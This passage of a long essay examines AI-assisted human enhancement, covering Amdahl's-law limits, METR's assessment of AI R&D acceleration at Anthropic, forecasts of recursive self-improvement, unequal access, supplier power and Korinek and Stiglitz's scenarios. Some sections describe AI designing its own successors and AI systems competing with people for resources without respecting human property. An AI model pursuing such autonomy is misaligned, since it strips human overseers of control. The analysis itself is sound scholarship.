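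Genetic enhancement is slower still. The forum post *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* argues that the most promising route is to create a child from a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with high IQ. The post acknowledges that the numbers in its summary table are made up, but it gives a calculation for one estimate. Existing genetic scores explain a little over 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is about 0.35, the square root of 0.12. A genome 10 standard deviations above average on the score would then add at least 3.3 standard deviations of IQ, or about 50 points.

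This calculation assumes that the relationship holds for genomes far outside the range of anyone who has ever lived, which nobody can check yet. Biologists also don't fully understand how to give such a cell the chemical marks on its DNA that healthy development requires. Even if a clinic solved both problems tomorrow, the child would still need 20 to 25 years to become a working researcher.

A gain of 50 IQ points over 25 years would be eight times as fast as the historical rise of 2.5 points per decade, but only the children concerned would benefit. It would be very slow compared with the progress of AI, whose time horizon has grown from seconds to hours since 2020. Editing the genes of adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but many of the relevant genes have had their effect by adulthood, and the editing tools can damage DNA. The same forum post gives two or three standard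 deviations as an optimistic upper limit on the gain from this method.

### Enhanced people designing better enhancements

Progress could accelerate if enhanced people used their new abilities to design the next enhancement. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses the general idea as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = design effort / resistance to improvement.

Nick Bostrom calls the effort put into improving intelligence "optimization power", which counts both the amount and the quality of the work. He calls the resistance to improvement "recalcitrance". If effort and resistance are both constant, ability rises by the same amount every year. If effort grows in proportion to ability while resistance stays constant, growth is exponential, because every gain adds to the effort behind the next one. But people tend to make the easy improvements first, so resistance can grow too.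 If it also grows in proportion to ability, the two effects cancel, and ability again rises by a fixed amount each year, even though the designers keep getting cleverer.

The speed of enhancement depends as much on how long each round of improvement takes as on how much ability it adds. If each generation of designers makes the next 10 per cent more able, ability doubles after a little over seven rounds. That would take around 180 years if each round means raising and educating a child, which takes about 25 years, but about 15 months if each round takes two months.

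Rounds of roughly that length already happen in AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. A researcher who uses one model to help build the next gets a better assistant within months. Her aided performance improves as quickly as the models do, even if her unaided ability stays the same. Each round of enhancement can therefore contribute to the next through better AI, without changes to the brain, but it still includes whatever work the AI can't do.

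### The limit set by human steps

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which an AI can help with 80 and a person has to do the other 20. If the AI makes its part ten times faster, the 80 hours become 8, and the project takes 28. That is about 3.6 times as fast as before. If the AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could never run more than five times as fast. For a human share *h* and an AI that speeds up the rest by a factor *k*,

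overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*), which can never exceed 1/*h*.

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. It assumes the human part doesn't grow, but faster machines can make more work for people. If checking the AI's output doubled the human part to 40 hours, the project would take 48 hours, and the speed-up would fall to about 2.1.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated output of a developer using every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, as a multiple of output without them.

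| Stage of production | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files edited | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The further a stage is from typing code, the smaller the gain. Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them.

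These estimates don't come from a randomized trial, and they miss most of the software that companies write for themselves. They are still a reason for some caution about the company that doubled its pull requests, because pull requests come in the middle of this chain. He and colleagues didn't measure how much more useful software the company's customers received.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines output from the stage before with fresh effort, such as review. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which describes how easily more code can make up for less review. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, and extra code is useless without extra review. They estimate *σ* at 0.25, which is close to that extreme. When *σ* is below 1, even unlimited output from one stage can raise the output of the next by no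 more than a factor of

(1 − *θ*)^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)),

where *θ* is the percentage by which the later stage's output rises when the earlier stage's output rises by 1 per cent. With *θ* at 0.8 and *σ* at 0.25, the limit is about 1.7.

This is well below the fivefold limit in the 100-hour project because the formula holds effort at the later stage fixed, whereas under Amdahl's law people can spend the time they save on the remaining steps. If a firm's programmers write code ten times faster but review it no faster, the firm gains little until it moves some of them into review. That change depends on managers as much as on the AI, which helps explain why output can keep rising for months after a firm adopts a tool.

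### Does the loop close inside an AI company?

AI companies are the best place to look for a closed loop, because their product is also their research tool. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

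Most of this was still human enhancement, with researchers controlling the work and using the models largely as assistants. In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. This figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge such gains. It could still be consistent with the overall pace only doubling, because by Amdahl's law, a twelvefold speed-up on about 55 per cent of the work would double the speed of the whole. The rest of the work may be delayed by, for example, waiting for experiments to run.

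In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson splits the loop in which AI accelerates its own development into three links. Better AI has to supply more research labor, more labor has to produce more total research effort, and more effort has to produce better AI. He thinks the findings most strengthen the case for the first link. A twofold speed-up without a matching acceleration in computing power also counts against the strictest bottleneck theories, in which extra labor achieves almost nothing without extra computers. A shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, and Davidson says whether progress would keep accelerating "could go either way".

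Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers go faster. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increases in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. The report is good evidence that progress at one company sped up, but weaker evidence of how much of the speedup was caused by AI.

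### Sudden or gradual change

People who expect a sudden change think the remaining human steps will soon disappear. Under Amdahl's law, those steps limit how much a project can speed up, so removing the last of them could feel abrupt. Cutting the human share of a project from 20 per cent to 10 raises the maximum speed-up from 5 times to 10. Cutting it from 2 per cent to 1 raises the maximum from 50 times to 100, though the AI has taken over only one more hour in every hundred. Steady automation could therefore produce modest gains for years, then much larger ones as the last human steps disappear.

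*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human help, less than a year away. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, also expects runaway progress in 2027. It adds that even in the AI safety community, most people think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

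If AI takes over the last steps that people do, however, the result is autonomous AI rather than enhancement. People might get extraordinary answers from it, but there would be little reason to expect them to improve those answers. A sudden change in AI could therefore shorten the period in which human-AI teams do better than AI alone.

One argument for gradual change is that the remaining steps are the hard ones. Companies can train AI much more easily on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as writing code that passes a test, than on tasks like choosing a promising research question. Some of the recent speed may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and reward takes up a sizable fraction of spending on compute. Firms also need months to reorganize their work around a new model, however capable it is.

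The two views lead to different expectations for the next few years.

| Measurement | Late 2026 | Expected if change is sudden | Expected if change is gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at Anthropic, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times | Keeps rising without a matching rise in compute or staff | Levels off, or rises only with spending |
| OpenAI agents' success on research tasks of four to eight hours | 35% | Nears 100%, with people rarely stepping in | Rises unevenly, with some kinds of work lagging for years |
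| AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff find useful | None | Many, within a year or two | Few, even as coding scores rise |
| Software releases after developers adopt AI tools | Up 30% | Start to catch up with commits | Stay far behind commits |

Software releases are the weakest of these tests, because firms could be slow to change even while AI advanced quickly inside the laboratories. Success on long research tasks is more informative, but the average can hide low success rates on the steps that matter. In October OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. If agents learned to monitor perfectly but still needed a person for most launches, the average would rise, but researchers would still have to wait for that person.

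## Who would have access, and on whose terms?

A better model helps only the people who can get it, and being able to open a chatbot is a very basic kind of access. One accountant may have a free version on her phone, while another works for a firm that pays for the strongest model available. A third may have that same model but get little from it because he has never learned what to ask. Most statistics group all three together as users.

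### Use by country and income

Microsoft publishes the broadest estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It starts from anonymized activity on its own software and adjusts for differences between countries in devices and internet access. The table compares the Global North, broadly the richer countries, with the Global South. Figures up to March 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and those for the second quarter from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

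| Period | Global North (%) | Global South (%) | World (%) | Gap, North to South (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 15.1 | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 16.3 | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 12.6 |

More than five billion people are in this age group, so 18.8 per cent is about a billion users. In October 2025, Sam Altman said ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users.

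The gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft reports, but the ratio has barely changed. People in the North were 1.75 times as likely to use AI as people in the South in the first half of 2025, and 1.78 times as likely a year later. Use grew by about a quarter in both regions over that year.

Internet access explains a good part of the difference. About 90 per cent of people in the North are online, compared with 66 per cent in the South. Dividing AI use in early 2026 by internet use gives about 31 AI users for every 100 people online in the North and 23 in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and nothing else changed, its rate of AI use would rise from 15.4 to about 21 per cent, closing nearly half the gap. The true effect would probably be smaller, because people who are offline tend to be poorer and less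 educated than those online.

AI use also varies with income and language. Microsoft's first *AI Diffusion Report* found that the gap with the North widened sharply in countries where output per person was below $20,000 a year. Use was also lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little text for training AI, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Language barriers can fall quickly. Japan had one of the fastest increases in use after models' scores on Japanese professional examinations rose from about 51 per cent to more than 90 per cent, though new national policies took effect around the same time.

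The United States leads in building AI but ranked only 21st in its use in early 2026, at 31.3 per cent, while the United Arab Emirates ranked first, at 70.1 per cent. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* also describes a significant divide between American cities and rural counties. South Korea gained almost 15 points in a year, which Key4biz's *L’Italia al 26° posto per l’uso dell’AI generativa secondo Microsoft* attributes to a government-backed effort to bring AI into schools, workplaces and public services.

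According to Key4biz, these figures count anyone who used AI even once in the whole period, so someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as a programmer who works with one all day. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* adds that Microsoft's measure leaves out some newer services, and that including them should raise China's figure in particular. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is also limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

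Infobae reports that people in the North use AI mostly to search for information and recommendations, while learning and acquiring new skills stand out in the South. A student who uses AI to learn English may gain more than someone who uses it for shopping recommendations, so the gap in benefit between the regions may differ from the gap in the number of users.

### Having the best version

In 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT free, for $20 a month, or for $200 a month with the most access to its strongest models. The $20 plan costs $240 a year, which is 0.4 per cent of a $60,000 income and 40 per cent of a $600 income.

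Valuable work also tends to need more computation. Anthropic (2026) measured this in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use its Claude models. A typical conversation about a task from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) as one about a task from the worst-paid third. Claude's more powerful Opus models handled 54 per cent of sessions in Anthropic's programming tool, compared with 10 per cent of conversations in its chat products. A person can therefore use Claude but rarely encounter the stronger models.

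The same report linked a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to their activity. Only 12 per cent of respondents were women, and women's share of sessions in the programming tool was 6.3 percentage points lower than that of men in similar occupations. Women probably used the strongest models less often as a result. But the survey covered existing users of one company's product, and about half of the sample were computer specialists and managers, so it doesn't show how men and women in general differ.

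Use of Claude is becoming more even within the United States but not between countries. In the March edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) reported that the top five states' share of use per person fell from 30 to 24 per cent between August 2025 and February 2026. But convergence has slowed, and Anthropic now expects the states to reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, up from its earlier estimate of two to five. Worldwide, the top 20 countries' share rose from 45 to 48 per cent.

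### Knowing how to use it

Anthropic also compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. These users might have brought easier tasks, so the researchers compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, such as valuing a company, and the difference fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when they also controlled for country, type of use and choice of model.

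Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) that the effect grows the longer people have used Claude. If practice causes this, people who started early could keep getting more from the same subscription. The Decoder notes that their advantage could reinforce itself, because success encourages more use, which builds skill.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Anthropic did not follow the same people over time, and those who found Claude useless had probably left before six months. Early users may also have already been more skilled. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and its judgments might favor the way experienced users write. Even if practice explained all 4 points, the difference would be modest, and a beginner could make up some of it with a few hours of good instruction.

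### Who gains most from the same tool

Two well-known field studies gave people the same AI and reached nearly opposite conclusions about who benefits. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved by about 30 per cent. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

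Otis and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to business performance. But performance rose by roughly 15 to 20 per cent among owners whose businesses were already doing well, and fell by 8 to 10 per cent among those who had been struggling. The exact figures differ between versions of the paper.

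The likely reason is that the support agents faced narrower problems and received more dependable advice. The assistant had learned from the company's own records, including how its best agents handled similar conversations, so it could pass their methods on to beginners. A Kenyan shop owner who asked how to increase sales might get a list of sensible-sounding ideas, some of which would lose money on the owner's street. An early, exploratory analysis also suggested that struggling owners asked about harder problems.

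An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose following a good suggestion earns a worker $10 and following a bad one costs $10. In a support center, the AI makes nine good suggestions and one bad one. A beginner who follows all ten gains $80. A veteran who rejects the bad one and already knew eight of the good ones gains only $10. Suppose a shop owner's AI instead makes four good suggestions and six bad ones. An owner who follows them all loses $20, while one who accepts three good ones and one bad one gains $20.

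People with the most to learn gain most from AI advice when it is reliable, but those who can best judge the advice gain most when it isn't. Better models could therefore make the benefits more equal by giving fewer bad suggestions. This isn't guaranteed, because people may respond by asking harder questions, and even a very capable AI can give poor advice if it knows little about the user's circumstances. Even if workers' performance becomes more equal, beginners' wages might not rise, because a company whose new staff perform like experienced ones could stop paying extra for experience instead of raising new staff's pay.

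### Restricted release

In 2026 some developers have reserved the most capable or least safeguarded versions of their models for selected organizations, so other people can't buy them at any price. The public gets a weaker model, or one that refuses dangerous requests. Some models, such as Anthropic's best internal model, are available only to the developer's own staff.

Software flaws provide the clearest security case for restricting access to AI models. A model that can find a weakness in a hospital's computer system is useful to both the hospital's security staff and criminals. Suppose hospitals need 60 days to write and install a repair, while a criminal needs five days to turn the weakness into an attack. If everyone receives the model on the same day, criminals have 55 days in which to attack. If hospitals and their suppliers receive it 60 days early, they can finish the repair before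 criminals get the model. Restriction may need to last longer for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, because protecting people from such a weapon would take longer than repairing software.

A model that is good at finding software flaws may also be good at designing products or drafting contracts, so a bank that receives it for security work could gain a two-month advantage over its competitors in its other work. Outsiders can benefit from any software repairs that the selected organizations publish, but they have no similar way to share in the commercial gains. A small hospital with unusual software may miss even the security benefit, because nobody in the program has a reason to examine its system.

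A developer could reduce this inequality by restricting only the dangerous ability and releasing the rest of the model. This is difficult when the dangerous ability overlaps with useful ones, as finding software flaws overlaps with writing good software. Safeguards that block criminals may also block a hospital's security staff. Publishing the criteria for access and setting a date for wider release would also help. Otherwise, outsiders can't easily tell whether access is restricted for security or to favor important customers.

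### What suppliers can do to their users

The price of an AI system depends partly on how badly its users need it. Suppose the bookkeeper can do work worth $5,000 a month with AI and $4,000 without it. A sole supplier could charge her almost $1,000 a month before she would be better off working alone. If she lost skill and could do only $3,000 worth of work alone, the supplier could charge almost $2,000 for the same product. If a rival sold an equally good system for $50, the supplier could charge only about $50 plus whatever it would cost her to switch.

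Someone who depends on an AI system is protected by being able to switch to a rival provider, but that protection may not last. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, suggest that AI companies are deliberately charging low prices to grow quickly. They also think the industry tends toward natural monopoly, because training a leading model is very expensive but a finished one can spread quickly to all the available computers. Current prices are therefore a poor guide to what a dependent user might pay later.

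A supplier can also withdraw the service, by choice or because it goes bankrupt. The blind patients left with abandoned implants in their eyes are an extreme example. *The impact of artificial intelligence* (Paić and Serkin, 2025), a short opinion paper by two physicists, argues that people can still go back to working without AI, much as pilots can override an automatic system, but may become less able to do so if they rely on it too heavily. It also warns that a few countries could come to control AI, as they do nuclear weapons. The paper favors international nonprofit development, and points out that the physics laboratory CERN gave the web's source code to the public in 1993. However, a leading AI model costs far more to develop than the early web did, so a nonprofit project would need much more funding.

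Changes to the AI's advice are harder to notice than a price rise or an outage. Suppose an AI adviser choosing between two equally good insurance policies picks the one sold by its owner's business partner 55% of the time instead of 50%. A customer who buys insurance once a year would never detect this, and an auditor would need about 800 test cases to have a good chance of detecting it. Across a hundred million customers, the bias would redirect five million sales.

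Suppliers also learn a great deal about their users. Anthropic's June report shows that requests for sleep advice peak at about 5 a.m. and that tax questions surge just before the American filing deadline. Anthropic published only combined figures and used a system designed to protect privacy, but the figures still show how much people tell chatbots about their lives, including worries they may not have shared with anyone else. A less scrupulous supplier could use that information to charge each person the most they would pay.

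Companies and public bodies have some defenses that individuals lack. They can negotiate fixed prices and notice periods, keep their records in a form that another system can read, and test a second supplier before they need one. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, these organizations can also run their own copy, though they would still need computers and people who know how to maintain it.

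### Rules on neural data and enhancement

A brain-computer interface also gives its supplier recordings from the user's nervous system. Legislators have begun to treat these recordings as a special kind of data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information obtained from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator through a consumer headset.

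Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, but the protection has gaps. Colorado's law covers such data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. California's definition excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, so a company that worked out someone's mood from their typing would not be handling neural data, even if a brain scan would have led to the same conclusion.

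In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought and to keep neurotechnology affordable. It advises against non-medical use by children, whose brains are still developing. It also warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity, and insists on explicit consent. These provisions are directly relevant to attention-monitoring headbands in schools and offices. The Recommendation isn't binding, so its effect depends on what each country puts into law. Consent can also mean little when someone would lose their job for refusing.

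Rules on enhancement itself are less developed. The European Union applies its medical-device rules to equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull, even when it has no medical purpose. Regulators elsewhere mostly review implants as treatments, weighing their risks against the benefit to a patient. To approve implants for enhancement, they would have to decide how much risk a healthy person may take for a better memory, and whether it matters that the person's employer suggested the implant.

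None of these rules covers most of the suppliers' powers. A company could protect neural data and still double the price of its decoder or end support for an implant. Before a company implants its first surgical device, a regulator could require it to set aside money for maintenance and removal.

### Korinek and Stiglitz on superhuman intelligence

The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, consider what could happen if money bought intelligence. They call this closing part "somewhat more speculative". They assume that AI exceeds human intelligence in all areas while the existing economic system survives, and then discuss two scenarios, one in which people merge with the technology and one in which AI develops separately.

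In the first scenario, people can buy enhancements, and greater intelligence makes them more productive. Human intelligence now varies little compared with the gap between humans and the next-closest species, but Korinek and Stiglitz think the wealthiest enhanced people could become many times more productive than everyone else. Rich buyers would have a strong incentive to keep upgrading because rivals might otherwise overtake them. Part of the benefit would be positional, meaning it would exist only because others lacked it. For example, if opposing lawyers both buy the same enhancement to win a case, only one of them can win.

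Everyone else would have to use technology that had entered the public domain. The faster the technology improved, the further these older versions would lag behind the best ones. Korinek and Stiglitz compare enhancement to healthcare, which some countries treat as a right and others allocate more by ability to pay. They note that life expectancy in the richest countries was two-thirds longer than in the least developed ones. Governments could differ in the same way on enhancement. For this scenario, Korinek and Stiglitz propose equalizing access before the gap opens.

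According to the paper, if the gap became large enough, the enhanced would be like a separate species, and the outcome would resemble the second scenario, in which ordinary people and AI systems compete for scarce resources. In that scenario, AI systems become steadily better at producing goods and cheaper to copy, while people need about as much food and housing as before. People benefit at first, because AI mostly uses things that people have little interest in, such as silicon. Later, the growing number of AI systems pushes up the price of land and energy.

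Suppose a family earns $50,000 a year and spends $15,000 of it on land and energy. If its income stays the same while those prices double every ten years, the cost reaches $30,000 after a decade and $60,000 after two, which is more than the family earns. Korinek and Stiglitz don't think people would necessarily starve, but the population would shrink if many couples decided they couldn't afford children.

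A family that owned its land and a share of the energy supply would be protected from the rising prices, unless it sold those holdings. The paper therefore suggests preventing people from selling their land and energy shares to AI systems, and giving people permanent rights to use energy. Alternatively, governments could pay everyone an income that rises with the price of scarce resources. Korinek and Stiglitz also consider halting AI progress, but doubt that this is feasible.

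One argument for redistribution is that it only replaces insurance that nobody could buy. In an ideal market, people could have bought this insurance before they knew whether they would be innovators or displaced workers, and the winners would then owe compensation to the losers. This is a reply to the objection that redistribution interferes with the market.

This reasoning depends heavily on its assumptions. The second scenario requires people to lose ownership of AI systems, but its remedies, as Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge in a footnote, require those systems to respect human property. In another footnote, they concede that AI might relieve the shortage of resources, since people use only about 0.1 per cent as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun. The first scenario assumes that richer people can buy much greater intelligence, and so far they can't. No implant makes a healthy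 person smarter, and a billionaire can use many of the same chatbots as a student with a $20 subscription.

What a billionaire can buy is far more AI working on his behalf. Growiec and colleagues show why it matters whether that AI is a tool for people or a replacement for them. They combine human work *H* and AI into total cognitive work *S* with the formula

*S* = (*βH*^*ω* + (1 − *β*)*AI*^*ω*)^(1/*ω*),

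where *β* sets the weight of human work and *ω* describes how easily AI can replace it. Take *β* as one-half and start with one unit each of human work and AI. If *ω* is −1, even unlimited AI can only double the total, because people become the scarce part. In a competitive market they would then receive nearly all the pay for cognitive work. If *ω* is 1, the total grows without limit as AI is added, and the human share of the pay falls toward zero.

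In the second case, income goes to whoever owns the machines, and ownership is much more concentrated than skill, because each person has only one brain but can own any number of computers. In the United States, the Gini index, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for holdings of public company shares. Growiec and colleagues therefore favor giving everyone a share of capital, or paying everyone a basic income from taxes on capital. A country that imports its AI would find this harder, since much of the profit would go to owners abroad.

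### Equal political standing

Redistribution could keep unenhanced people comfortable without giving them an equal say in how their country is run. In his 2004 essay *Transhumanism*, the political theorist Francis Fukuyama argued that enhancement would undermine equality before anything else. He thought equal rights rest on the belief that all people share a human essence that matters more than differences in skin color, beauty or intelligence. If some people turned themselves into something superior, they might claim greater rights, and everyone else could no longer appeal to a shared essence to refuse them.

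The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that equal moral status requires only enough ability to count as a person, such as being able to act on reasons and answer for what one does. On this view, everyone above that threshold has full status and extra ability doesn't raise it, just as a perfect score on a driving test earns the same license as a bare pass.

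Buchanan still saw a danger that enhanced people, if they were far enough ahead, might design courts, markets and elections that others couldn't follow, and then treat ordinary adults as too incompetent to take part. Particular rights can depend on ability even when moral status doesn't, which is why children can't vote or sign most contracts. Korinek and Stiglitz make a similar comparison for superintelligent AI, saying that a two-year-old could not effectively enforce property rights against adults.

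Buchanan has the better moral argument, but Fukuyama may still be right about how people would behave. Until the 1960s, some American states used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting, even though the officials who gave the tests were no more intelligent than the people they turned away. A real gap in ability would give people who wanted to exclude others a more convincing excuse.

A gap in ability would be easier to excuse as a natural difference between people if it were in their bodies, particularly if their children inherited it. That excuse is weaker when the gap comes from an external AI, because the disadvantaged could use the same system if someone gave them access. A court could offer every litigant the AI that the government's lawyers use, and a parliament could do the same for citizens who wanted to comment on a bill.

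## Would an early lead last?

An early adopter loses only part of its gains when others catch up. If a court offered the same AI to both sides, for example, a party that already had it would lose its advantage, but the judge would still get better arguments from both. How long the lead lasts depends on how quickly rivals can copy it and on what the leader does in the meantime.

### What remains when everyone has it

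Positional advantages, which come from outranking other people, disappear once everyone has the same enhancement. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places at a medical school, which admits the highest scorers in an exam. If only one applicant has an enhancement worth 20 points, it might lift them from 150th place to 30th. If all 1,000 applicants gain 20 points, the same 100 people get in as if nobody had the enhancement, and everyone has paid for it. However, their future patients still benefit from having doctors who reason better.

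Bostrom and Sandberg think most cognitive abilities do more than give one person an advantage over others. A good memory is worth having even if everyone else has one too, and a person who solves one of society's problems helps people who never used the enhancement. If enhancements were purely positional, they argue, each person's gain would be an equal loss to others, and people could get caught in a cognitive "arms race". Opponents of enhancement often assume that the benefits go mainly to the enhanced. Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, credit Allen Buchanan with naming this the "Personal Goods Assumption".

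Earnings data can't show how much of the benefit of a higher IQ is positional. Bostrom and Sandberg cite an estimate that one extra IQ point raises income by 2.1 per cent for men and 3.6 per cent for women. If the extra point makes people more productive, raising everyone's IQ by a point should make the whole country richer. If it only helps them beat other candidates to well-paid jobs, the country gains nothing, but the earnings figures for individuals look the same. Bostrom and Sandberg also mention economic models of the harm from lead in drinking water, which predict significant losses from a fall of a few IQ points. One of the two studies they cite for these models is also their source for the earnings figures, so it adds little independent support.

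A benefit can also last but pass to someone else. Suppose a translator charges $100 per document, and AI lets her finish two in the time one used to take. While her rivals lack the AI, she earns twice as much per hour. Once they all have it, competition might push the price down to $50, which would return her hourly income to where it started and leave her customers with the gain.

### Enhancements that go out of date

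In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, the philosopher Sparrow (2015) describes how people could lose a lead even if nobody copied them. He assumes that enhancements improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so that each looks clunky after five years and embarrassing after ten. If people can't replace theirs, the result is what he calls an "enhanced rat race", in which each group of young adults would start out ahead of everyone older but would soon fall behind younger groups. People now spend perhaps 20 to 30 years at their peak relative to others, and this would shrink to two or three years in their early twenties.

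People could suffer from this even if they had no interest in outdoing anyone. Someone who wanted a better memory for its own sake would still have to compete for jobs with younger people whose memories were even better. Some outdated enhancements could even be worse than none. Sparrow imagines a person who never learned to read because an implant connected them directly to the internet. The implant then stops working after its manufacturer goes out of business. He concludes that each individual could rationally accept such an enhancement and also want it banned for everybody.

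The argument applies most clearly to genetic enhancement. *Yesterday's Child* (Sparrow, 2019) gives the example of a child conceived in 2030, who has worse enhancements than one conceived in 2035 and can't exchange them, because the changes have to be made in the embryo. But Sparrow also notes that scientists would need a long time to find out whether a modification had worked. If they had to wait for each group of children to grow up, the technology probably couldn't improve every year. He accepts that if progress were slow enough for people to spend three or four decades with enhancements close to the best available, falling behind might feel much like ordinary aging.

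Sparrow's argument changes considerably when the enhancement is software. He says that people who can update their enhancements need not fear obsolescence. A 70-year-old and a 20-year-old who subscribe to the same chatbot get the new version on the same day. Their wealth might still matter, since Sparrow notes that the price of the newest electronics stays roughly constant while older features get cheaper. But someone who misses a year of payments can get the newest version by subscribing again, whereas nobody can update an embryo's genes this way. The main thing that goes out of date for a software user is their knowledge of how to use the old version.

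Implants would be a mix of the two, because a company can update the software but not the electrodes. Sparrow warns that surgery can leave scar tissue or remove tissue that a later device would need. He also suggests that some implants might work well only if the brain learned to use them in early childhood, as with cochlear implants for children born deaf.

### A model of copying

Suppose the leader's capability grows at a steady rate *r*, so that at time *t* it is *C*₀e^(*rt*), where *C*₀ is its starting level. Followers copy everything the leader does, but only after a diffusion lag *d*. Their capability is whatever the leader's was at time *t* − *d*, which is *C*₀e^(*r*(*t* − *d*)). Dividing one by the other gives

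leader's capability / followers' capability = e^(*rd*).

The result does not depend on how much time has passed. If capability doubles every year and followers are a year behind, the leader is twice as capable as they are this year and will still be twice as capable in ten years. The difference between them grows, for example from 2 against 1 to 200 against 100, but the followers always reach the leader's present level within a year. The table gives the leader's capability as a multiple of the followers'.

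| Diffusion lag | Capability doubles every 12 months | Capability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 24 months | 4 | 64 |

If the lag stays the same, the multiple rises only when the leader's growth speeds up. Suppose being ahead attracts enough money and talent that the leader in the one-year example starts doubling every six months. Over the next year, the multiple rises until the leader is four times as capable as the followers. It then stops rising because the followers' growth speeds up in the same way.

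The gap keeps widening only if every increase in the lead raises the leader's growth rate and followers can't copy that growth. Suppose the leader is *F* times as capable as the followers and the leader's growth rate exceeds theirs by *k* × ln(*F*). The logarithm of *F* then grows exponentially, doubling every ln(2)/*k* years. If *k* is 0.5 per year, a leader who is twice as capable as the followers today will be four times as capable after 1.4 years and 16 times as capable after 2.8. Nobody has measured *k* for enhanced people, and it could be zero.

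In the model, the multiple falls if the leader's progress slows, and if that progress stops, the followers draw level after one lag. A limit on how much AI can help people would therefore let the followers catch up.

### How long AI developers stay ahead

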